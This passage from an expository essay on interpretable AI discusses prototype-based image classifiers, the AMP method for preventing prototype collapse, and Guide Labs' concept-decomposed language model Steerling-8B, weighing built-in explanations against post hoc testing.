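The explanation depends on the reader seeing the same similarity as the network. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, found that similarity in ProtoPNet's internal space may not match what people see. Deliberate changes to an image, and even JPEG compression artefacts, could lead to matches that made no sense to a person. So although the arithmetic in the table is exact, a score of 0.8 for the wing might reflect its colour, its texture or the quality of the file.

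ProtoPNet was also one of the interpretable models that Kim and colleagues tested, and people in their experiments often could not tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### When prototypes become copies

Jia and colleagues address another problem, prototype collapse, in which the prototypes of a class become nearly identical and respond to the same part. They attribute it to neural collapse, in which classifiers late in training tend to give all examples of a class almost the same internal features. If the features of all grosbeaks approach one average, that average is also the best position for every grosbeak prototype.

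An explanation can remain just as class-discriminative when its prototypes collapse. If both grosbeak prototypes represented the wing, they would still show what separates the grosbeak from the grandala. But the explanation would present one piece of evidence as two and omit the rest of the bird.

Earlier methods penalised prototypes for being similar, which Jia and colleagues consider too weak, because the classification loss can outweigh the penalty. Their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), requires the prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another. If the columns of a matrix U are the prototypes u_1 to u_K, the condition is UᵀU = I, where I is the identity matrix. Each training step restores this condition exactly, so two prototypes can never coincide. The match between a class and a feature vector f is

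E = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · f)²

where σ_k is a learned weight that cannot be negative.

Right angles alone do not determine which parts the prototypes represent. Take f = (3, 4) and set both weights to 1:

| Prototypes | Contribution of prototype 1 | Contribution of prototype 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

With equal weights, both pairs give every input the same total, so they classify equally well. Yet one explanation credits two parts and the other credits only one. Jia and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and add two more penalties. One concentrates each prototype's response in a small area, and the other discourages the areas from overlapping. However, these are soft penalties, like the ones they criticise in earlier work.

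AMP also drives unnecessary weights σ_k to zero, so simple classes can use fewer prototypes, and a class can end up with only one active prototype. Although the constraint rules out duplicate prototypes, it therefore cannot guarantee that an explanation shows several parts.

On benchmarks whose classes are similar to one another, Jia and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy and significantly better causal faithfulness than earlier interpretable models. These results don't resolve Hoffmann and colleagues' objection, because two prototypes can be at right angles in the network's internal space and still look alike to a person.

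### A language model with named concepts

For a language model, every word in the vocabulary is a class. Gao and colleagues describe several designs in which the last step of choosing a word is a sum that people can interpret. Backpack models, for example, give each word several fixed sense vectors and predict from a weighted sum of them. The attention mechanism that sets the weights still depends on the whole context.

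Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present a much larger model, Steerling-8B, with eight billion parameters. The paper comes from the model's developer, Guide Labs, whose team includes Julius Adebayo, the lead author of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Guide Labs made all the measurements of Steerling-8B reported below and used language models as judges in some of them.

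Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. For each position, a transformer computes a list of numbers h. A concept module then splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,700 named concepts, such as a scientific topic or a tone of voice. The part u is a similar sum over roughly three times as many concepts without names, and ε is whatever remains. The logit of a word y is then

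S_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the word's weight vector. This splits the logit exactly among the concepts and the remainder. Subtracting the contributions for "is" from those for "are" would also give an exact contrastive explanation.

As with B-cos maps, an exact sum proves little by itself. Since ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts would add up to h even if the concept weights were random. What ties the concepts to the prediction is the training:

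- A concept loss compares the active concepts with labels for each passage, which another model had assigned automatically.
- A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones leave over.
- An independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating information in the named ones.
- Random removal of part of ε, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, discourages the model from relying on the remainder.

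Madsen and colleagues measure the result by concept contribution, the share of the absolute contributions to a logit that comes from k and u. It reached 0.876 after the main training and 0.893 after instruction tuning. But the measure doesn't distinguish named concepts from unnamed ones:

| | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly readable | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
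| Mostly unreadable | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.9 |

A high score therefore shows that the remainder is small, but people may still be unable to understand most of the prediction. Gao and colleagues classify designs with such side channels as intrinsic, but note that these designs give up some fidelity for better performance.

The names also have to fit the concepts. In a small study, nine people saw lists of words typical of passages with a given concept label. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people later rated possible names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. This is fair evidence that the names suit the labelled text, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal concepts match their names, a question similar to the one Hoffmann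 and colleagues raised about prototypes. A language model that judged the words each concept promotes gave an average rating of 3.81 out of 5.

### Input words and training data

Steerling-8B also attributes its output to words in the prompt. It uses integrated gradients, a post hoc method, with the mask as the reference. The mask is a better reference than a black image or a row of zeros because the model is trained to treat it as missing information. However, integrated gradients also runs the model on mixtures of the mask and the real word, whereas ordinary training includes only the mask and the real word themselves.

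The system retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the passages are similar to the output, not that they influenced it. The labelling model encoded the stored passages, so an additional network has to translate Steerling-8B's internal state before the search.

### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They evaluated the base models on seven tests and the instruction-tuned versions on six. The scores are averages in percent.

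| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored about 11% below the average of the others, which the paper describes as competitive. After instruction tuning, the gap grew to about 26%. These comparisons don't show how much of either gap is due to interpretability, because the models also differ in their data and computing power. The competitors are also small models that were no longer current in 2026.

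The paper's experiments with smaller models are more informative because they compare the same kinds of model with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computing power. In both families they tested, prediction error fell faster with the module. They attribute this partly to the smallest models, where the module took up most of the parameters (about 89% in a model with ten million) and made performance worse. At eight billion parameters, its share is about 4%. The results suggest that the module's harm to performance does not grow with model size, but a comparison with an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the module would be a better test.

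### Guarantees or tests

Madsen and colleagues accept that post hoc methods "can in principle succeed". They object that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing guarantees that an explanation of the resulting model will be valid. For example, a probe (a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's internal values) can be highly accurate even if the network never uses the concept. Deletion tests have a similar weakness when the model has never learned what a missing input means.

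They require five things of an interpretable model:

- The prediction uses the components that the explanation names.
- The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes those components.
- The training prepared the model for such changes.
- The names describe the components accurately.
- The named components account for enough of the output.

In Steerling-8B, the algebra guarantees the first two when the concepts in the final sum are changed directly and the remainder is held fixed. Training with masks largely provides the third for missing words. But the accuracy of the names and the share of the output they explain have to be measured, as with a post hoc method.

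Changes made earlier in the network were less predictable. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a concept by adding its vector in the transformer's layers. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they added the vector. They then trained the model to respond to such changes, and its steering scores improved.

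They also argue that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, so even a faithful explanation depends on which model a training run happened to produce. Steerling's fixed list of concepts gives every training run the same vocabulary, though not necessarily the same attributions. This objection matters less to a patient or a defendant, who needs an explanation of the model that made the decision.

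Defenders of post hoc methods can reply that an explanation doesn't need a guarantee if someone can test it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* takes this view, treating explanations as hypotheses. Gao and colleagues, who favour intrinsic designs, grant that post hoc methods that change an internal component and measure the effect on the output are more faithful locally. Sridhar and colleagues' correction for erased inputs suggests that some of the missing conditions can be supplied after training.

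Tests cover only the components and inputs that someone has tried, and Gao and colleagues point out that many small causal findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. A built-in sum is available for every prediction with almost no extra computation, but it begins only after the transformer has done most of its processing. If Steerling-8B activates the wrong concept, the sum shows how that concept affected the next word, but finding out why the concept became active still requires a post hoc method.
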